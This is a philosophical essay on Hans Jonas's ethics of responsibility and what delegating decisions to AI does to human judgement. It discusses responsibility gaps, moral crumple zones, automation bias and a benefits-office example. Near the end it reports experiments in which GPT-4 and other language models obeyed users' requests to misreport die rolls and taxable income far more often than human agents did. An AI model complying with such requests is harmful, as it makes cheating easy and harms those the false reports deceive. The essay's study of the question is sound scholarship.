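Farrell compares parents and statesmen on eight points and finds that they differ on several, mainly because citizens are adults. Parents are responsible for everything about a small child, but politicians could have such responsibility only for people with no control over their own lives. Adults also already have values, and a ruler who tries to shape adults as an artist shapes his material will probably need violence, as Stalin did. Parents can also finish their task, whereas people always need government.

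Jonas saw part of this problem. He wrote that subjects who called the tsar their father were in some way treated as immature, and that modern states of every kind were becoming more paternalistic. Yet he still gave the statesman a responsibility that extends from citizens' physical safety to their happiness. With capable AI, a government could come much closer to fulfilling that responsibility than any government of his time, by choosing the best school, treatment and job for each citizen. It would provide the total care Jonas described while breaking his rule that care must keep the future open. The rule should take priority, because Jonas introduced it to describe how total responsibility must treat free beings.

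### What would destroy the capacity

If bearing responsibility is part of genuine human life, Jonas's imperative forbids destroying the capacity for it. This is an interpretation, and it still needs an account of what would count as destroying the capacity. That depends on whether people have lost the capacity or only stopped using it, how many have lost it, and whether they could get it back.

A person can keep a capacity without using it, like a retired judge who could still decide cases. Delegating a decision leaves a capacity unused, and if that were enough to destroy it, all delegation would violate the imperative, including delegation to a human colleague. It is less clear what it means to possess the capacity. Jonas compared it to the capacity for speech, which he thought inseparable from being human. A child who grows up without hearing a language has this capacity in the sense that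 she could have learned to speak, but she cannot say a sentence. If the imperative protected only this inborn potential, hardly anything short of extinction or a change in human biology could violate it.

The chapter's account of upbringing supports a stricter reading, in which later generations need the developed ability and not only the inborn potential. If the potential were enough, parents would have little to do. Research on skill loss can help show whether people can keep this ability without using it. Causal power is a special case, because a new regulation can remove it overnight without impairing a person's judgement.

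How much capacity for responsibility is lost also depends on how many people are affected. A hospital can replace one surgeon who loses her judgement, but if all surgeons lose theirs, nobody can take responsibility for an operation in the way they used to, although teachers and engineers may be as responsible as ever. Some skills can be lost without reducing this capacity. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars are as capable of responsibility as before, unless somebody's safety still depends on that skill.

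Jonas's two models suggest that the number of people who must be able to bear responsibility depends on the kind of responsibility. Jonas thought that most people have no talent for government, so politics needs only enough capable people and a population that can produce their successors. Parenthood is everyone's concern, so the ability to care for a child has to be widespread. A few hundred engineers with the power to overrule the world's AI systems would probably be too few even for politics, because their successors would have to come from a population with no practice in judging public questions.

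Jonas gave one reason to expect people could recover from such a loss. In another note to *The Concept of Responsibility*, he wrote that the results of educating children are less final than those of other actions, because every child's spontaneity allows a "new beginning". A generation that never learned to judge could therefore have children who do. But these children would need teachers, real cases to practise on and the authority to decide them. If all of these had disappeared, recovery might take decades, and people would meanwhile depend on the systems they wanted to replace. They could also have lost the political control they would need to take the decisions back.

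Some components are harder to recover than others. People who have lost power usually know it, and people who lack knowledge may find out when a prediction fails. But someone who has lost receptivity, and no longer notices that others depend on her, is unlikely to realize it. The loss could therefore last a long time because nobody tries to repair it.

On this interpretation, delegation violates Jonas's imperative most clearly when it leaves later generations in general without the developed ability to bear responsibility or a practical way to regain it. A smaller or temporary loss may still wrong particular people, such as the defendants and patients in Susienka's argument, but condemning it requires a reason other than the imperative.

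A government that needlessly risks later people's capacity for responsibility acts irresponsibly even if they keep it, just as a gambler with a family is irresponsible even when he wins. A very reliable AI system reduces the risk of bad decisions but not the risk that people will lose this capacity. Farrell quotes Jonas's warning that political leaders "must not gamble" unless they have no other choice. A government might have to accept the risk to stop an epidemic, but it would hardly have to do so to shorten the queue at a licensing office.

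Each component is vulnerable to a different kind of delegation, and software that only supplies information can be enough to remove receptivity.

| Component | Delegation that could remove it |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The AI decides alone, and nobody can stop it or reverse the result. |
| Knowledge of consequences | The AI recommends, and its users no longer know enough to recognise bad advice. |
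| Receptivity to a claim | The AI selects and condenses the facts, so its users stop noticing the people who depend on them. |
| Freedom to act against one's own interest | The AI recommends or decides subject to veto, and anyone who overrules it pays so high a price that refusal is no longer a real option. |
| Readiness to answer | The AI decides or recommends within a chain of users and suppliers, and each of them can blame another or the software. |

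## Jonas's arguments that a comfortable future can still be a failure

People who have lost the capacity for responsibility may not miss it. If AI systems run their hospitals, courts and schools well, these people may live longer and more safely than people do today, and nearly all may be satisfied. Welfarists, who hold that an outcome is good or bad only because of how well individuals fare in it, would then ask what has gone wrong. Jonas gave three arguments that bear on this question, though some fit AI better than others. He argued that later people's capacity to have duties matters more than their happiness, that some ways of solving human problems deprive people of dignity even when the problems are solved, and that human activity loses its seriousness once machines do everything necessary.

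### Duty before happiness

In *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas (1979) considered a simpler theory before making his argument about duty. In this theory, people will exist in the future anyway, and once they exist, they can blame earlier generations for carelessly ruining the natural world or human nature. We can foresee this complaint, so we have a duty not to give them cause for it. Jonas thought the theory might be good enough in practice, but he had two objections to it.

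Jonas objected that a pessimist could escape the duty by having no children and blaming those who do. In Hitler's time, he often heard desperate emigrant couples say that nobody should bring children into such a world. He considered his other objection more decisive. If our successors are content with what we have done to them, they will not complain, and under the theory we will have nothing to answer for.

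Jonas replied that contentment is the last thing we may wish for later people if they can have it only by losing their dignity and vocation as human beings. Claremont Review of Books quotes his conclusion: "The absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation." We would have to accuse ourselves, because the people who lost these things would see nothing to complain about.

This reply depends on distinguishing wishes from duties. Later people will grow up with the institutions and machines we leave them, so their wishes may be our own product. A generation could satisfy its successors by shaping what they want. Jonas held that we do not create their duties in this way, because those duties stand above both them and us. He concluded that making it impossible for later people to do their duty is the real crime, and that frustrating their wishes, however blameworthy, comes second.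 He therefore asked us to protect their capacity to have duties and to recognise these duties as their own, which he feared modern technology might take from them. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* quotes him in English as saying that their right to happiness would be "a precarious criterion".

Jonas counted making happiness possible among our duties to later people, and he objected to contentment only where people had given up their dignity to get it. But he ranked other things far above happiness. In the 1973 essay, he wrote that the series of generations ought to continue "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness". In the book, he called responsibility a burden that we impose on our successors, and said we would not ask them whether they wanted it even if we could.

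Jonas told a story about his father that shows which burdens he had in mind. His father, the eldest of nine children, was an excellent pupil, but he left school early to earn dowries for his sisters and to pay for his brothers to attend university, which he had wanted to do himself. The sacrifice grieved him all his life. Jonas did not know whether his uncles' lives had been richer than his father's, but he was sure that they had not been more moral. He still thought that public grants should spare talented people such frustration. The duty to later generations is therefore to leave them able to carry burdens like his father's, and it does not justify preserving any particular burden.

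Jonas's argument applies to people who approve of delegating decisions to AI because they have never known anything else. In a town, for example, software might arrange all care for the elderly, detecting falls, booking nurses and telephoning anyone who has had no visitors. The old people are well, and their adult children are glad to be free of worry. The argument is no objection to this software if the children could still see what an ageing parent needs and provide it. But their satisfaction does not excuse whoever set up the system if they have never learned to do so.

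A welfarist might reply that Jonas is imposing his own ideals on the future. Many Europeans in 1700 would have said that descendants without religion had lost their vocation, however happy they were, and most people today would not accept that as a reason to have kept them religious. Jonas can answer that preserving a capacity demands less than imposing an ideal, because people who keep the capacity for responsibility can still choose to use it very little, a choice they would not have if they lost it. But this answer is not completely neutral. If the capacity survives only through practice, people have to practise it, including some who would prefer not to.

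Welfarists also have reasons to distrust manufactured contentment. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. The sons and daughters in the town know only one way of life, so their approval carries little weight on Mill's test. If nobody in their generation knows the alternative, people alive before the change have to make the comparison. A welfarist who accepts this nearly agrees with Jonas, but not entirely, because people who have known both ways of life do not always choose responsibility, as with the many managers who retire early and never regret it.

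A more cautious welfarist would keep human judgement as insurance, since the software could fail or fall into the wrong hands. Jonas would recommend much the same policies for any system that could go wrong. The two would disagree only about a system that never failed, where the question is again whether responsibility is valuable apart from its results.

### Bypassing people's own judgement

In the 1973 essay, Jonas discussed controlling behaviour with drugs or brain electrodes. He assumed that people would use these methods for defensible and even admirable aims. He thought that treating mental patients for distressing symptoms was clearly beneficial, but that it was a short step from relieving a patient to relieving society of people who are difficult to manage. He asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn, whether doctors should pacify aggressive people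 electronically, and whether anyone should stimulate people's brains to make them happy, regardless of whether they had anything to be happy about. He expected companies to take an interest in using such methods to improve employees' performance.

Jonas objected to all this "regardless of the question of compulsion or consent" and of any undesirable side effects. Each time an impersonal mechanism replaces "the human way of dealing with human problems", he wrote, people lose some of their dignity as persons and society moves closer to a collection of "programmed behavior systems". His objection doesn't depend on force or side effects, the usual grounds for complaint, so it must be to the replacement itself.

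Jonas thought that results were only part of the question, because it also matters what kind of individuals make up a society. For example, a teacher can show a bored pupil why a subject matters, and the pupil may be convinced or may disagree. A drug could make the pupil work just as hard and get the same marks, but without giving her any reason that she could accept or dispute.

Jonas believed that the answer depends on people's image of what a human being is. De Oliveira (2025), in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*, reads Jonas's ethics as an attempt to protect this image, above all from biotechnology, and criticises programmes to perfect human beings for lacking such an image. A company that drugs its staff can measure improvement by their output, but output measures their work rather than the people themselves.

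The argument is harder to apply to AI, because behaviour control changes a person, while an AI delegate acts in the person's place. Two neighbours who quarrel about noise could each take a pill that makes them placid, or they could let their personal AI agents negotiate a settlement overnight. Both methods solve a human problem by an impersonal mechanism, but only the pills change the neighbours' motives. After the negotiation, they have missed one occasion to use their judgement, but they are as capable of arguing or making peace as they were before. Delegation is the step towards programmed behaviour that Jonas describes only if they miss so many occasions that they lose their judgement, and his essay offers no evidence about whether that would happen.

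The argument is also too broad as it stands. A traffic light is an impersonal mechanism that spares drivers from negotiating at every junction, and nobody loses dignity by stopping at one. Jonas's reference to "human problems" could narrow the argument to problems that people can solve only by taking part themselves, such as making an apology. If a man's agent writes and sends his sister a well-worded apology without his reading it, he has not acknowledged doing anything wrong. The agent could pay her for a broken window without this problem, because she needs only the money.

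The objection to bypassing applies most directly where AI acts on people as well as for them. A health service might test which reminders get similar patients to take their pills, then choose the wording for each patient accordingly. A patient may have agreed to the programme, and his health may improve, but the service selects each message because it works, whether or not it gives him a good reason. This resembles the drugged classroom, though less strongly, because he can still think about the message.

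In the same passage, Jonas mentioned but did not develop a difficult choice between "preempting care" and "enabling care". The distinction suits AI better than his examples do. If a man has lost his voice, software that lets him speak in his own words is enabling care, while software that answers his friends for him is preempting care, even if both run on the same device.

The welfarist reply to the bypassing argument is strong where an adult chooses the mechanism for himself. A man with a violent temper may take medication because it works, and his family is safer. If he had to overcome his temper by reflection alone, his children would bear the risk for the sake of his dignity. The medication may also help him listen to reasons he used to be too angry to hear. Jonas's approval of treatment for psychiatric patients suggests he would accept this case. But then what matters is whether the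 person can judge and act better afterwards, and the objection to bypassing largely becomes the concern for people's capacity for responsibility. Jonas has a stronger case for setting consent aside when the effects reach other people, because parents who agree to drugs in schools today cannot consent for the pupils of the next century.

### Bloch's utopia of leisure

The German Marxist Ernst Bloch described a future without compulsory labour in *The Principle of Hope* (1959), and Jonas wrote his own book partly as a reply. Suárez Muller (2023), in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism*, gives two main reasons for Jonas's hostility to utopias: he linked them with totalitarian violence, and he thought they relied on exploiting nature without limit. Jonas's critique of leisure depends on neither. He had already argued that the earth could not supply the food, materials and energy for universal abundance,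 and that waste heat would set a final limit even if it could. He then supposed that abundance was possible and asked whether anyone should want it.

Karl Marx wrote that the realm of freedom begins where labour imposed by necessity ends. In Bloch's version, machines do nearly all the necessary work. Bloch did not want this to leave people idle, so he proposed that their hobbies become their occupations. Jonas thought people would then lose their spontaneity, their freedom, and finally their dignity.

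People enjoy a hobby partly because they do not have to do it. Jonas once met a chemist who talked about growing roses with such passion that Jonas doubted his devotion to chemistry, but the man later won a Nobel Prize for his scientific work. Jonas concluded that a hobby complements serious work and would become tedious if it had to replace that work. He would have bet that an engine driver who collects butterflies gets more satisfaction and self-respect from driving than from collecting.

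Jonas gives the loss of freedom a political cause. The state would pay for everyone's hobbies, and it would fear that people with nothing to do might turn to drugs or crime. It would therefore require everyone to have a hobby and prove they were practising it, perhaps by handing in what they made. Officials would test people's aptitudes and steer them away from expensive pastimes. Jonas joked that these officials would at least have solved the problem of occupation for themselves by finding occupations for everyone else.

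Jonas considered the loss of reality the most serious. Claremont Review of Books quotes his remark that what people did in such a society "could as well be left undone" without real damage. He expected this knowledge to make them weary of life. He contrasted the Phoenician sailor, who endured storms on unknown coasts to make a profit, with someone who sails for sport, and refused to call the Phoenician's worries less worthy of a human being. In his view, freedom consists in struggling with necessity, and without necessity it is like a force that meets no resistance. He remembered how enthusiastically the well-fed youth of Germany had greeted the war in 1914, and thought that people deprived of anything serious might long for a catastrophe.

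Jonas admitted that people who asked less of themselves might be comfortable in Bloch's utopia, but he argued that the peaceful death of human dignity would still be a catastrophe. He thought anyone who cared about dignity should fear such contentment for future generations. He also observed, mentioning Aldous Huxley's novels, that a well-supplied population busy with hobbies looked suspiciously like what technical progress would produce under any political system. His critique therefore also applies to societies where Bloch is unknown.

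Jonas thought that demanding intellectual work would remain the last real work because by its nature it could not change. That assumption is out of date. AI systems now do part of that work, so scientists and judges could end up in the position he foresaw for factory workers. A clerk with a full-time job can be in that position as well. If software would pay or refuse every claim in the same way without her, she could leave her work undone, just like the hobbyist, and the only consequence would be that she had broken her employer's rules.

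Jonas's critique has a weakness that matters more for AI than for Bloch. Necessary work is serious because somebody needs something, and need is often a misfortune. A doctor's work is serious because her patients are ill, but she should not want them to stay ill so that she can keep it. So the seriousness of work is no reason to leave a disease uncured or a danger in place. Jonas explains what people would lose if nothing depended on them, but that loss does not justify preserving the need. Suárez Muller, who thinks Jonas was wrong to separate responsibility from utopian thinking altogether, suggests a less severe position. On this view, a society can envision a better future, including one with much less drudgery, and hold itself responsible for reaching it.

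Welfarists can also deny that unnecessary activity is empty. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and he argued that people in utopia would spend their lives playing. Mountaineers who could take a helicopter to the summit climb anyway and find it worthwhile. Their leisure can be more serious than Jonas allowed, because a climber who holds her partner's rope has his life in her power and so is responsible for him in Jonas's sense. But if a machine could hold the rope more safely, her partner would be taking an extra risk by choosing to trust her instead, so that she could be responsible for him.

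Jonas expected personal relationships to survive in Bloch's utopia, along with their jealousy and grief, but he doubted they could make up for the loss. He described friendship as an alliance for or against something in the world, and marriage as a sharing of cares over a lifetime. With no common task, he thought, people would have only each other to feed on. He exaggerated, because retired couples manage without a trade or a mortgage. But they often look after grandchildren and each other in illness, so their lives are not a good guide to a society in which machines do that as well.

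### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a life can feel good and still lack something important. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to connect for life, because we want to do certain things rather than just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than one people have made.

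The machine resembles Jonas's example of happiness produced by stimulating the brain. It is a poor model of delegation to AI because its users are mistaken about their lives. Patients whom an AI system treats do recover, and they may know that it treated them. Bloch's hobbyists are not deceived either. On Jonas's account, they suffer because they know that nothing depends on what they do.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which brings about in the real world any result that its user would have produced. This is much closer to a capable AI agent, since its user gets a real novel or a real settlement with the neighbours. Nozick still found it disturbing because such machines would live our lives for us. His example separates this loss from the harms of bad decisions and deception.

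Hedonists, who identify well-being with pleasant experience, can question the reactions Nozick relied on. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already connected to a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Nearly half chose to stay when he gave them no details about the life outside. Some people may therefore refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Other welfarists can accept Nozick's point and count real achievement as part of a good life, or hold that people fare well when they get what they want, which for most people includes doing things themselves.

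Nozick appealed to what we care about, so his argument loses much of its force for a generation that would be glad to have a machine live its life. Jonas had exactly that generation in mind, since he held that we might have produced its wishes ourselves. Nozick also considered one person's choice about her own life, which she could in principle reverse, whereas Jonas was concerned with what all later people would be able to do.

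### Danaher on moral agents and moral patients

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, comes closer to Jonas's concern in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019). A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer for what she does. A moral patient can benefit or suffer from what others do, and others owe her consideration. Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient. Danaher argues that the spread of robots and AI could make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and so reduce them to patients. Machines could have this effect just by doing enough for us, even if they were neither hostile nor more intelligent than people in every respect.

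Jonas understood upbringing as a process that, in Danaher's terms, turns a patient into an agent. If automation left adults as patients, it would undo what their parents had achieved. This can happen even to busy people, like the hobbyists in Bloch's utopia. Someone who makes pots all day has few occasions to act as a moral agent if no one depends on him.

Danaher argues that liberal democracies presuppose citizens who can take responsibility, so a loss of agency would threaten the values on which such societies rest. Jonas would add that it would be a loss even in a society with other values. Danaher is also more hopeful than Jonas about leisure. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he again worries about the suppression of moral agency, but he defends a future in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits that serve no outside need. One can therefore share Jonas's fear about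 agency without sharing his low opinion of hobbies.

A welfarist might answer Danaher that people who no longer decide about medical scans or insurance claims could give more attention to their families and towns. Their agency would then move instead of shrinking. This is a serious possibility, and Danaher cannot rule it out without evidence about what people do with the time and whether willingness to take responsibility in one area depends on having it in another. If AI systems took over in all these areas at once, agency would have fewer places left to move to.

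### The argument that bears most weight for AI

The argument from duty matters most here. It applies to a system that acts in people's place, which the bypassing argument covers only in part, and to people who still have jobs and serious interests, whom the critique of Bloch mostly leaves out. It also addresses the welfarist view directly, because Jonas designed it for cases where future people have no complaint. One can also check whether people in a hospital or a ministry still have the capacity for responsibility without first deciding what makes a life dignified.

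The argument still needs a reason to value responsibility apart from welfare, and Jonas's derivation of one is open to dispute. A weaker duty not to leave later people unable to judge and act for themselves may be enough in the case of delegation. Either way, anyone who uses the argument must show that delegation removes the capacity for responsibility. Even if it does, the errors that delegation prevents might justify the loss.

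The other two arguments help show where such a loss is likely. The argument about bypassing points to systems that manage people's motives, because these can weaken people's judgement even while they go on deciding. The critique of Bloch casts doubt on whether exercises alone can preserve responsibility. If an AI system gave every verdict, a court could have its judges decide the same cases afterwards for practice. The judges might keep their knowledge of the law, but their decisions would not affect whether any defendant went to prison, and a judge who had only worked this way would never have had to answer to a defendant.

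## Decisions that people approve but do not control

An official who approves an AI system's recommendations all day may believe she is making decisions, even though every outcome would be the same without her. A judge giving practice verdicts, by contrast, knows that they send nobody to prison. The official's approval is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but does not change decisions.

### From the form to the signature

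Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged back claims a disability allowance. He must state on the form whether he can lift ten kilograms. He can do it once and then has to lie down, but he can only answer yes or no, so he ticks yes. A program that a supplier trained on past decisions turns his answers into a score, which falls below the ministry's threshold for refusing claims. An official, who has six minutes for each claim, sees a recommendation to refuse, a three-line summary and a button marked "approve". She presses the button to accept the recommendation, and the refusal goes out under her name.

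The man's knowledge of his back is lost at the first step. The supplier knows how it trained the program but has never heard of him, and the ministry chose the threshold without looking at any individual claim. Only the official deals with him by name. She can reject the recommendation, but to judge whether she should, she would need to know about the lifting, and nothing on her screen gives her a reason to ask.

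According to Buddeberg, a human reviewer must know the system well enough to follow its proposals, be able to give the moral and legal aspects of each case their due weight, and have enough time to examine it critically. Buddeberg welcomes human review but thinks it is often unclear whether anyone could supply such reviewers. If nobody understands how a system reached its result, even a reviewer who is willing to answer for that result cannot justify it to the person affected. At best, the reviewer can explain why the office uses the system.

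One response, set out in *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026), is to assign different responsibilities to designers, operators and supervising institutions. This makes it easier to find out who neglected a duty. But the supplier, the ministry and the official could all do their tasks properly without anyone asking the man about his back.

### Responsibility gaps

If the refusal is wrong, it is hard to say who is to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between real alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it has control and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle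 is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is responsible.

This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because the machine has done harm and nobody had enough control over it to take responsibility. The manufacturer may be able to show that nearly all its lifts perform well, but Matthias replies that we cannot tell from a statistic who is responsible for this particular wait.

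Matthias considered having a human expert check every result, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the software. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. He argued that if an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. This argument is weaker now that hospitals and offices use AI alongside experts. He also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them to follow, and that argument still applies.

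*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) finds that some philosophers accept the gap, some think it can be closed and some deny that it exists. Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement that nobody designed. It may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible, but Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program that made them adaptable. By this reasoning, one can hold a minister responsible for installing a system whose error rate he knew. That closes only part of the gap, because the minister can explain why he accepted a certain number of wrong decisions, but not why the man with the bad back received one.

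*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are several responsibility gaps and that some arise even with machines that do not learn. One is the difficulty of blaming anyone for harm. Another is a gap in active responsibility, in which people are unaware of their obligations or are not able or motivated to fulfil them. This gap comes closest to Jonas's concern because it can exist where nothing has gone wrong, as when the benefits office makes a correct decision but no one there has judged the claim.

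### The moral crumple zone

People often get blamed for a machine's failure even when they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

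Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and design, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they did so because their instruments were misleading.

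Aviation law can have a similar effect. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight a computer controls. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish notes that news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

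In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, LAist reported. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

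Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, even though her case looks like a moral crumple zone. According to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), federal investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause. Elish's criticism applies better to the job itself, since people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds. A fair judgement would blame Vasquez for looking away, but it would also blame Uber for relying on her constant attention.

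Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to unknowingly give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. Wrong benefit decisions usually come to light slowly, through appeals, so the public may blame ministers rather than officials. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after its tax office had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of risk scores. Managers, however, can still discipline the official who signed the letter.

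### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

Blaming the official seems fair if she would have caught the system's errors by paying more attention, but more attention may help very little. Suppose her office decides 10,000 claims a year, each with a yes or a no. The system gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and officials working without it get 6 per cent wrong. The errors are independent, so officials are no more likely to be wrong about the claims the system gets wrong than about any others.

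The system is then wrong about 200 of the 10,000 claims. Officials get 94 per cent of these right, which is 188. They get the other 12 wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they agree with the system and nobody notices the errors. Of the 9,800 claims the system gets right, officials get 6 per cent wrong, which is 588. They therefore disagree with the system on 776 claims and are right about 188 of these, or 24 per cent.

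So an official who disagrees with the system is wrong about three times out of four. The office would make 600 errors a year if officials always insisted on their own answer, and 200 if they always deferred to the system. A sensible official who knows these figures defers. Once all her colleagues do the same, the office would make the same decisions without them, even though none of them has been lazy or careless.

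In general, the odds that the official is right in a disagreement equal the system's odds of error divided by her own. Here that is 2/98 divided by 6/94, or about 0.32 to 1. As the system improves and the officials stay the same, her chances fall:

| System's error rate | Disagreements per year | Official is right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,360 | 1,880 | 80% |
| 6% | 1,128 | 564 | 50% |
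| 2% | 776 | 188 | 24% |
| 0.5% | 644 | 47 | 7% |

Human review is most useful while an AI system performs poorly. An office may introduce review at that stage for good reasons and keep it long after the system has begun to make better decisions than the staff.

In practice, the errors will rarely be independent. A system trained on officials' past decisions may misjudge the same claims they do. If officials also misjudged all 200 claims that the system got wrong, they would disagree with it only on 400 others, and be wrong on all of them. If they never misjudged the same claim as the system, they would catch all 200 of its errors but also reject 600 correct recommendations. They would then be right in 25 per cent of disagreements, which is the highest figure possible with these error rates.

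Officials can do better only if they can tell which of their disagreements with the system they are likely to be right about. Suppose that in 100 of the 776 disagreements they have information the system lacks, such as what happens after a claimant has lifted a box, and that they are right in 90 of these. By overriding the system in those cases and deferring in the rest, they would reduce the office's errors from 200 a year to 120.

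One kind of error may also be more serious than the other. A man who is wrongly refused an allowance may lose his home, while a wrong payment costs the state some money. If an official has a 24 per cent chance of being right when she disagrees with the system, whichever way it decides, she should still side with the claimant whenever a wrong refusal is more than about three times as bad as a wrong payment. People have to judge how bad each error is, because error rates don't measure that. But once someone has made that judgement, the ministry can build it into the system's threshold, and the official again has nothing to add.

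### Automation bias

The officials in this example form their own view of a claim before they defer. Many real reviewers see the recommendation first, which can affect what they notice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, even when other information shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent. A good system would make errors far less often than in this experiment, which could leave reviewers less watchful.

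Training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases and scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the group whose advice was correct. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the instruction helped.

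The problem may not be specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice from either source if it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The third experiment, conducted with civil servants, did not find this pattern. The paper suggests that the scandal over the Dutch tax office's fraud accusations had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A reviewer who favours advice that fits a stereotype could make a biased system worse by correcting it mainly when its advice goes against her prejudices.

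Automation bias and the sensible deference in the benefits office look the same from the outside, because in both cases officials almost never overrule the system. But better training or more time could help a biased reviewer notice errors, while an official who defers for good reasons would still defer.

### Whether people cheat more when they delegate

People who instruct a machine face a different temptation, which is to let it do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, puts the number of participants at more than 8,000.

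In the basic task, participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they specified which number it should report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they chose example data to train it, about half were. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were. The results were almost the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

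The fall from 75 to 15 per cent is the most informative result because a machine did the reporting in both groups. The groups differed in how explicitly participants had to ask for a lie. Some of those who chose a middle setting on the dial may have had no particular lie in mind, and the dial did not require them to specify one.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. In the die task, they asked models to cheat about as often as they asked people to. In a task about reporting taxable income, they wanted models to declare 83 per cent of it and people 85 per cent. But when participants asked for the maximum amount of cheating, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time in the die task and 26 per cent in the tax task, even though they could earn a bonus by obeying. GPT-4 complied 93 and 61 per cent of the time, respectively.

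Köbis and colleagues found similar results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The models tested are now out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did. The stakes in the die task were a few cents, and the experiments do not show whether people who delegate become less honest over time.

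The results still matter for public offices. A manager who wants to save money by refusing valid claims would have to tell human staff to do it, and some would object. With an AI system, he could set a spending target and leave the rest to the software. The human agents who refused to cheat gave up money, so they used the freedom to act against their own interest that Jonas's theory requires. An office that replaces such people with AI loses their refusals, even if its managers are no worse than before.

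### What European law requires

European law gives human review a large role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

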